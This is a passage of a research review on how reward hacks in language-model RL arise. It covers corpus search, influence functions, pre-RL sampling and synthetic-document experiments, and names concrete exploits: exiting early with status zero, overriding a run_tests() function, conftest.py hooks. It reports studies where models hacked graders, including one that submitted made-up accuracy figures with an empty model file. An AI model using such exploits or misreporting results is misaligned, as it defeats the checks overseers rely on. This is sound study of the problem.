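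### Why these measures fit actions badly

Renaming variables is enough to make a known trick look new. The three-line always-equal class described earlier has 13 tokens and nine 5-grams, counting each name, keyword and punctuation mark as one token. If the corpus contains this class and an agent writes it with a class name and an argument name that do not occur in the corpus, seven of the nine 5-grams include a new name. Originality rises from zero to 78 per cent, although the exploit works exactly as before.

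Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured how renaming affects search tools. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 code snippets, replaced some frequent names with random strings, and checked how high each tool ranked the true source. Their metric, mean reciprocal rank, is the average over all fragments of a score that is 1 when the source ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. With 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace scored 44.3 per cent, while their own tool, which compares embeddings and then short code fingerprints, scored 89.6 per cent. Their tool seems to have been tested on a mixture in which only half the fragments went through the renaming step, which would favour it. But heavier renaming lowered its scores by only a few points in a separate test, so this could explain only a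 small part of the gap.

Stock exploits also tend to be short. An import and an exit call take roughly seven tokens in Python. On fragments of that length, OLMoTrace scored 26.1 per cent and the newer tool 10.5 per cent, because such short pieces of ordinary code have too many possible sources. Gurioli and colleagues also consider only exact and renamed copies. They exclude code that does the same job in a different way, because it may not have a single identifiable source. Their test therefore doesn't cover a model that has learned one way to end a program but writes another.

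The opposite error is to treat a new exploit as familiar because its steps are ordinary. Suppose an agent lists a directory, prints a configuration file and copies one file over another. Thousands of tutorials contain each command. But if the grader reads its expected answers from the overwritten file, the agent may have found an exploit that nobody has described. The file names might produce some unseen n-grams, but a session with the same files and no exploit would produce them too. The earlier hypothetical agent that adds blank lines to its program, because the file's length sets the grader's random seed, is an even clearer case, since blank lines are extremely common in training text.

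Embeddings handle new names better, but they don't solve this problem. An exploit depends on how an action relates to a grader, and the text of the action shows only the action. The same exit call is harmless in a maintenance script but an exploit in a submission whose grader relies on the exit status. To judge whether an exploit is new, researchers have to describe that relation in words and search for it.

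### Coding the novelty of an early exit

"Coding" here means assigning a case to a category by a fixed rule, as social scientists do with interview transcripts. For the early exit, the work starts with a description of the mechanism that leaves out the programming language and the names of functions:

> The submission ends the test process before the tests can record a failure, and it returns an exit status that the grader treats as success.

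As with the four-step scale, researchers should settle how they describe the exploit before they search. "The submission makes the grader report success" would be too broad, because it also covers edited test reports. A description that named a particular Python function would be too narrow.

The search then has to cover both code and prose. In Python, the code could call `sys.exit(0)` or `os._exit(0)`, or raise `SystemExit`. `sys.exit` raises an exception that surrounding code can catch, whereas `os._exit` ends the process immediately, so one may work against a grader that blocks the other. Other languages have equivalents. Since most matches will come from scripts unrelated to testing, researchers can restrict the search to files that also contain test code and read a random sample.

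A document may describe an exploit in prose without including any code. For example, a programmer might complain in a bug report that a test job passed because the program quit before the tests ran. Exact matching will miss most such descriptions, so this part of the search needs embeddings, several phrasings of the query, and someone to read the results.

For each passage, the reader decides whether it shows only the technique or also its use to cheat a test. The closest passage determines the code:

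| Closest passage in the corpus | Example | Code for the early exit |
|---|---|---|
| A program exits with status zero, with no test involved | A script stops because it has no files to process | Recombination if other documents explain how graders read the exit status; otherwise possibly discovery |
| An early exit makes a test run look successful by accident | A bug report about a test job that stays green | Adaptation |
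| Someone uses an early exit to get past a test | A description of the hack in a paper | Recall |

Decisions about whether a passage shows cheating will be noisy. When Gurioli and colleagues had three language models rate the similarity of 1,262 pairs of code fragments on a five-point scale, all three agreed exactly on only 44 per cent of the pairs, although their ratings were within one point of each other on 83 per cent. Identifying cheating is probably harder than rating similarity, so at least two readers should classify each passage independently, without knowing what the model under study did.

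Besides the passage's content, researchers need to record when it first appeared, when the corpus was collected, and when the model's training data ends. The model can't have learned from a passage published after its training data ends.

Researchers should test a search on passages they know are in the corpus, preferably ones that describe a trick in unusual words, before they treat an empty result as evidence that the corpus doesn't contain an exploit. If the search misses four out of ten of these passages, an empty result can't support a claim that the agent discovered the exploit.

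Finding an exploit in the training text shows that the model could have recalled it, but the model might have worked it out anyway. Gurioli and colleagues likewise say that their tool does not establish that a similarity results from memorization.

### Published exploits in later corpora

Researchers who study reward hacking publish descriptions and examples of the hacks. Gui's list of known ways to hack coding rewards includes exiting early with a success status, special-casing the test inputs, and modifying or deleting tests. An appendix to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is more explicit, printing a prompt that names the Python exit call and explains that the call returns status zero before the test reaches any assertions. The appendix also includes a complete special-cased solution to a list-merging task. Under the protocol above, the passage on the exit call belongs in the table's last row.

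Any web crawl after publication can pick up a paper that describes an exploit. Suppose a model invents an exploit in March, researchers describe it in May, and a new model trains on text collected in June. If the new model uses the exploit, it may only be recalling the paper. Researchers therefore have to check each model's own training text before saying that it discovered an exploit.

Besides papers, training text can include incident reports that describe exploits in detail and public fixes for broken graders, which often show what was wrong with them. If agents commit exploit code to public repositories, later models may learn from that too. How much of this material recent corpora contain seems to be an open question.

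Older models avoid some of the problem. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses models from late 2024, which it describes as the last generation before RL on automatically checkable tasks became a standard part of training. It concludes that any hacking it observes originates in its own training runs. Using these models rules out habits from earlier RL of that kind, but not recall from pretraining, since their training data already included years of public code and, quite possibly, papers on reward hacking. Recall can be ruled out only for exploits published after a model's training data ends. An older model may also be too weak to find those exploits by itself, in which case its failure is little evidence of what a stronger model could discover.

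### Tracing a behaviour to its causes

Corpus search finds training text that resembles a behaviour, while training-data attribution tries to identify the text that caused it. A model may have been trained on an exact description of an exploit and learned nothing from it, but learned what it needed for the exploit from documentation that doesn't cover tests.

The ideal experiment would remove a document, train the model again from the start, and compare the results. Results vary randomly between training runs, so the comparison must be repeated many times, which takes a lot of computation even for small models. *LoRIF* (2026) specifies 2,550 training runs to check 50 individual examples on a small GPT-2 model, with 50 random seeds for each comparison.

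Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining. The usual score for a training document z and an output z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which changing the model's parameters increases that loss fastest. The Hessian H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters, and its inverse corrects for some parameters moving more easily than others. A high positive score means that training on z should make z′ more probable. Simpler gradient methods leave out H and measure only how closely the gradients for z and z′ align.

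The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the curvature there is well behaved. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate these assumptions, and that the standard fixes change what the score measures.

Probe methods use activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a text. Xiao and Aranguri studied a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. They represented a change in the model's behaviour by subtracting the activations for its old response from those for its new one. For each training pair, they likewise subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched the direction of the change in behaviour.

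### Influence scores and retraining

Researchers can check attribution by asking whether high-scoring documents contain the relevant material, or by changing the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can identify the training examples that teach a model a particular property, either a grammatical construction or a fact. They trained one model on a corpus containing such examples and another on the same corpus with all of them removed, and confirmed that only the first had learned the property. The examples that influence functions scored highly were relevant on average but did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the method, model size and property. Earlier work on larger models, which Sindlinger and colleagues summarize, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-scoring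 ones in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

The evidence from changing the data is more troubling. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions on four language models to find the instruction-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. They took 2.5 per cent of the examples from each end of the ranking and retrained the models with those examples either deleted or doubled in weight. Influence functions are meant to predict the effects of such changes, but the effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. In very small preliminary tests, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) found a negative correlation between influence scores and the measured value of the data in several domains.

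The rankings still contained some information. Luo and colleagues kept the questions in highly ranked examples but rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage declining. The models' behaviour moved in the intended direction, and much further than when the team rewrote randomly chosen examples. Influence functions had found examples where edits had more effect, but they had not reliably predicted what the original examples contributed, which is what matters for tracing an exploit's origin.

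Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) got better results in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful example makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. A model they trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the training examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. Each result is an average over 12 training runs.

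The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Paulo and colleagues removed a much larger share of a small, uniform dataset, and they computed influence on the contrast between good and bad answers, which would filter out features common to both. They also found that influence scores worked best on the model used to compute them. An attribution result for an Olmo model would therefore be only a rough guide to a closed frontier model, even if both were trained on the same documents.

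Xiao and Aranguri had clearer success with their probe. They had noticed that OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of about 378,000 training pairs, reduced this compliance by 63 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced it by 78 per cent. Ranking all the pairs with the probe would cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model acting as judge. But the cause of the behaviour was fairly concentrated in one kind of pair, where the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused it.

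An early exit probably has no such concentrated cause. If a model learns from ten thousand scripts that status zero means success, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing. Each script would get an influence score near zero, even though deleting all of them might remove the knowledge. Better approximations would not fix this. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of influence functions, and its validation required training 270 small models with different groups of data removed. Finding no influential document for an exploit therefore does not show that the model discovered it, because an exploit with thousands of sources would give the same result.

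### Attribution during reinforcement learning

RL adds another difficulty, because the model generates its own training data. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution where the cause was known. He first used a few supervised examples to teach a model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, then, early in an RL run, gave a bonus reward to some attempts that contained the second word. A closely matched earlier experiment had shown that such boosted attempts contribute to the behaviour. Removing them and retraining made it 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of random attempts made no difference.

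The gradient methods picked out the boosted training steps at more than four times the rate of chance. But a control that ranked the steps by the size of their gradients, without using any information about the behaviour, also picked them out, and it matched or beat the best attribution method in two of the three runs. Gradient size identified these steps because the RL algorithm compares several attempts at the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them when they all receive the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with bonuses had large gradients.

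When Nautiyal tried to find the individual attempts responsible, the results differed between runs, and even between two fresh samples of attempts from the same trained model. But in all three runs, the gradient of the trigger word alone pointed in the expected direction, provided he built the comparison from responses in which the model had used the word. Over a whole response, the rest of the text obscured this signal.

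A real exploit would cause the same confusion. On a task where most attempts fail, an attempt that passes creates a difference in reward and a large gradient, whether it exits early or solves the task honestly. An attribution method that mostly detects large gradients can't distinguish the exploit from the honest solution.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a simulator instead of gradients. The simulator tracks how often a model solves, hacks or fails each training task, and it learns from a few small RL runs how success or hacking on one task spreads to others. It can then identify tasks that contribute disproportionately to hacking. In later RL runs, acting on its predictions delayed the point at which hacking became dominant. The experiments covered two kinds of loophole and two model sizes. The method traces how a hack spreads once it has appeared, so it doesn't show how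 the model came to know the hack.

### Reward hacks and pretraining text

No published study seems to have searched a model's pretraining corpus for that model's reward hacks, or used attribution to trace a reward hack to pretraining documents. Among studies of reward hacking, the closest is by Deng and colleagues, who trace the hacking to RL tasks.

The closest work on pretraining text concerns emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified activation patterns that, when amplified, made models give misaligned answers. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one triggered these patterns, using an open corpus because the models' own pretraining data is not public. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents did not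 reliably make them misaligned, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did.

Given this result, finding a forum post about early exits is not enough to conclude that it taught a model to use them. A document can closely match a behaviour in content and still fail to produce it, possibly because its form is so different from the tasks on which the behaviour appears. But Vetter and colleagues tested whether the documents alone were enough to change an already trained model, so pretraining could still have supplied knowledge that later training turned into behaviour.

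An Olmo model would be a good choice for a first study of reward hacks. Searching its corpus under the protocol above would take fairly little work because the indexing tools already exist. Establishing cause would be much harder because researchers would have to remove whole groups of documents and pretrain the model again. Few laboratories have the resources to do that except with very small models, and a model small enough to retrain hundreds of times may be too weak to exploit a grader.

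## What sampling a model before reinforcement learning shows

Before a reinforcement learning (RL) run, researchers can give the starting model the tasks that RL will use, sample many attempts, and count how many contain the exploit. This takes much less compute than pretraining a model again to find the source of an exploit. If some attempts contain the exploit, RL only had to make it more frequent. If none do, RL may have led the model to something new, or the researchers may have sampled too few attempts to see it.

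### Base rates, surprisal and pass@k

The base rate p of an exploit is the probability that a model produces it on a task before training on that task's reward. Surprisal states the same quantity in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ p

An exploit that occurs in one of every 1,024 attempts has a surprisal of 10 bits, so keeping only the attempts that contain it requires 10 bits of selection.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

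pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers normally report the average over a set of tasks. "Success" usually means passing the grader, but the formula works equally well if success means that an exploit appears.

The average base rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose a model produces an exploit in 0.9 per cent of attempts on a tenth of the tasks and never on the others, for an average base rate of 0.09 per cent. With 770 attempts per task, the average pass@k is about 10 per cent. If the base rate were 0.09 per cent on every task, the average pass@k would be 50 per cent.

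### The overwrite-tests loophole

One group of researchers applied this design to a real exploit, using Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. They trained it on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Their grader called a function named `run_tests()`, which contained the test cases. If a submission defined a function with the same name, it replaced the grader's, so a function that checked nothing would let any answer pass. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not that it could be replaced. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the grader's, and as an attempted hack if it replaced the function at all.

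Before training, Qwen 3 4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. The researchers then ran RL for 200 steps with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model began to hack regularly after about 80 to 100 steps. After training, the models hacked in about 79 per cent of their answers to new problems. In another 14 per cent, they solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never hacked, so practice at coding did not cause the rise.

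Before reinforcement learning, 0.09 per cent of the model's answers were hacks. GRPO drew 16 answers per problem, so each group had a 1.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.9991¹⁶) of containing at least one hack. An even chance of seeing one would take about 770 answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so at the starting rate about one step in five would contain a hack, and the first 80 steps would produce about 18 hacks in total.

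GRPO also gives rare successes extra weight, because it measures each answer's score in standard deviations from the group's average. If eight of 16 answers pass, each pass is one standard deviation above the average. If only one passes, it is √15, or about 3.9, standard deviations above. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, only a hack can pass, so a rare hack gets this extra weight.

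The figure of 0.09 per cent is uncertain because it may rest on a single answer. The researchers' standard evaluation drew ten answers to each of 113 test problems, and one hack among those 1,130 answers would give 0.09 per cent. If the estimate does rest on one answer, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.5 per cent, or from 15 bits down to 8. The bottom of that range is unlikely because the hack took over quickly, whereas at 0.002 per cent a run would probably reach step 80 without sampling a single hack.

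Reinforcement learning could strengthen the first exploits even if they were not attempts to cheat. Programmers often write a small test function next to their solution, and a prompt that mentions `run_tests()` invites one. Under this grader, that function replaces the real tests. The researchers worried about such confusion, so they tried a more detailed prompt meant to make clear that the evaluation function should raise errors. They ran this version once, and the model still learned to hack, though only in about 21 per cent of answers.

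In another version of the experiment, a perfect detector removed every hack before the model could learn from it. Hacking still rose to 0.9 per cent. The researchers suspect that training reinforced related behaviour, such as replacing the tests alongside a correct answer, and that this made hacking more common too. When they penalized hacks instead of removing them, the rate stayed near zero. How often a model produces the full exploit before RL can therefore understate how readily it will learn it, because RL can also reinforce a more common behaviour that leads to the exploit.

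Qwen 3 4B is a starting model but not a base model. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems, describes it as a base model fine-tuned on the reasoning of a more capable teacher model. Qwen 3 4B's early hits could come from pretraining text, from the teacher, or from neither.

### When no sample contains the exploit

If an exploit has a base rate of p, then n independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest rate that zero hits can plausibly hide:

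p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. After 1,000 attempts without a hit, researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per cent, but not that it is zero. An RL run like the one above draws 51,200 answers, and at a rate of 0.3 per cent about 150 of them would contain the exploit. The `run_tests()` hack had about a 40 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. Researchers would need about 3,300 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

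Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model normally gives every possible next token some positive probability, so no answer of permitted length is strictly impossible. In practice, an answer can still be too unlikely to appear in the number of attempts drawn. They also define success rates under the sampling settings in use, which matters for exploits because a common setting drops the least likely tokens at each step. If researchers measure the base rate with that setting and the RL run samples without it, an exploit that begins with an unlikely token could be impossible in the measurement but possible in training.

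### Amplification or expansion

Researchers have also sampled models before reinforcement learning (RL) to test whether RL teaches them new ways to solve problems or makes existing ones more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

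A model can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning. They checked the 25 hardest questions that the starting model had solved at least once in one set of school problems, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. They concluded that RL had concentrated the model on solutions it could already produce, but had also made it lose some of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern on a small scale. It identified 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered wrongly before RL and correctly afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

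Wu and colleagues tracked individual problems instead of averages, since a model can gain some problems and lose others while its average stays the same. Across all benchmarks combined, each of the eight trained models in their main comparison lost more problems than it gained, although gains equalled or exceeded losses on a few individual benchmarks. RL still had large effects on problems the starting model could already solve. On a graph-colouring puzzle, it raised single-attempt success from 12 to 96 per cent, although the starting and trained models both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts.

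Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, claims to settle the question with a theorem. (RLVR stands for RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer.) Liu treats a model as a mixture of strategies that it applies across many problems. Training for a time τ changes the share of strategy j from w₀,ⱼ to

w_τ,ⱼ = w₀,ⱼ e^(τfⱼ) / Σₗ w₀,ₗ e^(τfₗ)

where fⱼ is the strategy's average success rate over all problems. More successful strategies grow exponentially relative to the others, and since the shares must sum to one, the others shrink. Suppose each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems. Liu proves that any update that raises the average success of a single attempt must then lower success on some problem. If the losses reach the hardest problems, the starting model wins when both have enough attempts, which is the reversal that Yue and colleagues observed.

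The theorem explains the reversal well, but it can't show that RL never invents anything, because Liu's mathematical model assumes this. The list of strategies is fixed from the start, and the formula only multiplies existing shares, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. The proofs apply to this idealized process, and Liu makes no claim about any particular language model beyond what published curves show.

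### New solutions from longer training and from composition

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from ProRL, a method for unusually long RL runs on a wide mix of tasks. Its developers report that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed even with extensive sampling. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the gains appeared on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the starting model did poorly.

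Wu and colleagues tested two of the ProRL models. The later one solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved within the sampling budget, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. On three kinds of puzzle, the earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of attempts. So reinforcement learning seems to expand what a model can solve, but only slightly and on a few kinds of task. *MATH-Beyond* is consistent with this. It selects problems that a model fails to solve in 1,024 attempts, and three RL-trained versions of one small model solved fewer than 10 per cent of them.

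Stronger evidence comes from artificial tasks in which researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model several functions that transform text strings. RL then enabled it to apply two functions in succession in combinations it had not seen, and the skill extended to longer chains. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with this one. When a model already knew the separate steps of an algebra calculation, RL lengthened the chains it could handle only if earlier training had included some two-part chains. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, RL on separate skills rarely helped with problems that needed both at once, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy.

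Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, come closest to answering the question of origin, because they wrote the pretraining data. They pretrained a small model on simple rewriting rules, such as one that replaces "dff" with "b", then used RL to teach it to reduce long strings to a single symbol. The harder strings needed more steps than the permitted length allowed. On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to do several rewrites in one step, which the pretraining data never showed. On the scale from recall to discovery, this is recombination, because each new step validly combined known rules.

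Their reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so a model could also have passed by making an illegal rewrite. A comparison method that imitated successful attempts learned many illegal rewrites, while GRPO kept them rare. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that GRPO strengthens whatever is more common in successes than in failures, and that the illegal rewrites also occurred in many failures. But an exploit that works every time never occurs in a failure, so GRPO strengthens it, as it did with `run_tests()`.

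RL has nothing to strengthen when every attempt at a problem fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes training on an ordered sequence of problems to get around this. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that a version of Qwen3-4B fully solved none of the problems in one family of programming puzzles, with 128 attempts at each, but solved them all after RL in several stages.

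Ordinary RL runs on mathematics probably achieve most of their gains by amplifying solutions the model could already produce. The controlled studies show that RL can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, at least when it already has the component skills and training leads it through easier cases first.

### From mathematics to exploits

These findings carry over to exploits only in part. Yue and colleagues trust pass@k for programming because a model is very unlikely to pass every unit test by guessing. This is a fair answer to concerns about luck, but when a grader has a flaw, pass@k counts exploits along with honest solutions. Researchers who want the base rate of an exploit have to classify the passing attempts, as the `run_tests()` researchers did with a second set of tests that the model could not access.

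A mathematics problem usually needs its own solution, whereas one exploit may pass every task with the same grader. Liu's theorem has an exception for this case. If one strategy does at least as well as every other strategy on every problem, concentrating on it raises the score on every problem. Nothing in the reward then keeps RL from training the model to use such an exploit all the time. The score is only a proxy, however, and honest solutions disappear as it rises.

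Liu's formula also gives an estimate of how much a low base rate slows this down. If all honest approaches are treated as one strategy that passes 20 per cent of the time, roughly Qwen 3 4B's success rate on its training problems, and the exploit always passes, then the exploit's odds grow by a factor of e^(0.8τ). Its share of attempts rises from 0.09 per cent to half at τ ≈ 8.8. An exploit that starts a thousand times rarer reaches that share at τ ≈ 17.4, only about twice as late. But the formula describes training with unlimited samples. In a real run of 51,200 answers, the rarer exploit would appear 0.05 times on average, so most such runs would never sample it and RL could not amplify it.

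Unlike the models in most of these studies, agents can also examine their surroundings before they act. The probability of an exploit may be tiny when an attempt begins and high once the agent has opened the grader's source code. A base rate measured from single answers without tools would not reflect this increase. Yue and colleagues themselves list interaction with an environment over many turns among the ways RL might produce abilities the starting model lacks.

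### Text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds

In 2017 DeepMind researchers published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games in which an agent's reward can differ from a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, for example, an agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can collect reward by stepping on and off one tile instead of completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the games into text and gave them to four language models without training the models on them.

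All four models scored higher on the visible reward than on the hidden one in several games. In Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut carries a visible penalty only while a supervisor is present, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. In Tomato Watering, where an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered, the same model averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden one.

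The evidence that these untrained models were exploiting anything is mixed, although Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's symbol, the possible moves and a few recent steps, but not the goal or the reward, so a model had little information for choosing an exploit. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they seem more likely to have ignored the supervisor than to have exploited its absence. GPT-5-mini did step back and forth on one tile in Boat Race, but its hidden score was slightly higher than its visible one. Telling one of the larger Qwen models to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so some of the failure came from not knowing the task.

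The models could well have read about the original games, whose code and descriptions have been public for years. Çağatan and Zhao kept their prompts minimal for this reason, but a model might still recognize the layout of a grid. Their main worry was that it would then imitate safe behaviour. Recognition could also lead a model to the exploit, because a description of Boat Race normally explains it. In a game about interruption, however, the strongest Qwen model mistook the tile marked "I" for an object to collect and, after the game shut it down, concluded that it had picked the object up. This is evidence against recall, because a model that remembered the game would probably have known what the tile did. A better test would keep each flaw but change the layout and symbols.

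Çağatan and Zhao then ran RL on four Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored near the minimum, without the gap between visible and hidden reward that appeared later. After training on Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached about 22 on the visible reward and about 0 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that RL produced the gap. Their evidence for this is convincing, but a low average score before training does not show that the models never made the moves the exploit requires. The exploit is to go back and forth, which takes two particular moves in a row. An agent choosing at random among four directions makes them about once in 16 tries, so a model could find the exploit without having seen it in training text.

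### Two models from one base

Researchers outside the large laboratories rarely have access to a frontier model from before its RL, so some compare related models instead. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models a command line and access to files, and tested them on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Every task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, such as reading a file of answers that the designer had left nearby. Thaman used a set of rules to classify each exploit from the logs of the runs.

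Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, V3 received mainly supervised training, while R1-Zero went straight to RL. V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of runs (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The difference appeared in all four task families.

Thaman calls this an observational comparison because all of the later training differs, not only the use of RL. The comparison of V3 with R1-Zero also lacks the base model, so it can't show how much of the difference RL caused. If the base model's exploit rate was about 0.6 per cent, RL raised it more than twentyfold, but if it was already 10 per cent, most of the difference arose because V3's supervised training suppressed exploits.

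The two models also used different kinds of exploits. V3's were mostly leaks, in which it read answers it was not supposed to have, while R1-Zero more often faked intermediate steps or tampered with the evaluation. In one run, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never loaded the trained model that submissions had to include, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file. It is unclear from the rates whether R1-Zero was better at spotting flaws like this or just more willing to exploit them.

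Models from other companies follow the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9 per cent, and o3, which had much more RL for reasoning, had a rate of 11.8 per cent. These models also differ in capability and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that RL caused the difference.

The benchmark also illustrates that a model's base rate of exploits depends on the tasks, so a rate of zero on one set may not hold on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, though Thaman gives an upper limit of 1.3 per cent for the rate. On harder versions with the same shortcuts available, they used exploits in 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of runs, respectively. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder versions.

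### Typicality and provenance

A base rate indicates how typical an exploit is of a model's behaviour, which is a different matter from where the exploit came from. The two can vary independently:

| | Probable under the starting model | Improbable under the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| **Documented in the training text** | Special-casing visible test inputs, in a model with no training against it | A trick from one obscure bug report, or a famous trick that instruction tuning has taught the model to avoid |
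| **Not documented in the training text** | A flaw in a new grader that is obvious to any agent that reads the code | Adding blank lines to a program because its length sets the grader's random seed |

Sampling a model before reinforcement learning can show whether it already produces an exploit, but not whether the exploit appeared in its training text. The probability that the model produces the exploit depends on both what it learned in training and what the prompt and files reveal, and the probability alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers have to search the training text to find out whether it contains the exploit.

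Before RL, the `run_tests()` hack was in the right-hand column, at a rate of 0.09 per cent. Its row is unknown because Alibaba has not published Qwen's training text. About 100 steps of RL moved the hack to the left-hand column, while Qwen's pretraining text stayed the same.

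## Experiments that put knowledge of the exploit into training

Researchers can't check whether Qwen's training text described the `run_tests()` hack, but they can run experiments in which they teach a model about an exploit through documents or worked examples, then run reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks where the exploit works. If the model learns to hack and an otherwise identical model without the added text does not, the text supplied something that RL needed, most obviously knowledge of the exploit.

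The text can have this effect without changing the model's visible behaviour much. If it raises an exploit's rate from one in ten million answers to one in 2,000, a test with a few hundred answers would probably miss the change. But an RL run of 50,000 answers, which would almost certainly have contained no exploits before, would now contain about 25.

Without an untaught model for comparison, an experiment shows that a model trained on such text can find the exploit during RL, but the model might have found it without the text. An article about a trick may also make the trick seem normal, and a worked example encourages the model to copy the trick as well as explaining it. The better experiments therefore measure, before RL starts, what the model knows and how often it hacks.

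### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The usual way to add knowledge is synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on invented documents that take certain facts for granted. Researchers first write down the facts. Yuepeng Hu and colleagues, who ran the copying experiment with the `conftest.py` exploit, used seven, including that exploiting vulnerabilities in grading code is misaligned behaviour. They then instructed a language model to write realistic documents from a fictional world in which the facts are true. Such documents can be news stories, research papers or blog posts, so the same facts appear in many different wordings.

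Next, the researchers train the model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. They can use the documents alone or mix them with ordinary text. *Shallow Beliefs* mixed about 56,000 invented documents with an equal amount of standard pretraining text. A base model is then instruction-tuned on examples that contain no hacks. During the RL that follows, the prompt doesn't mention the exploits, so the model has to draw on what it learned from the documents.

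MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They wanted to know whether a model that learns to hack also becomes misaligned in unrelated ways, a question that did not depend on where the hacks came from. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, they diluted one set of documents until only 1 per cent of the text described reward hacking. They then ran RL in coding environments where a model could cheat with early exits, always-equal objects and `conftest.py` hooks. Yuepeng Hu and colleagues cite the study to support their view that the hacks that appear in RL come from what a model already knows.

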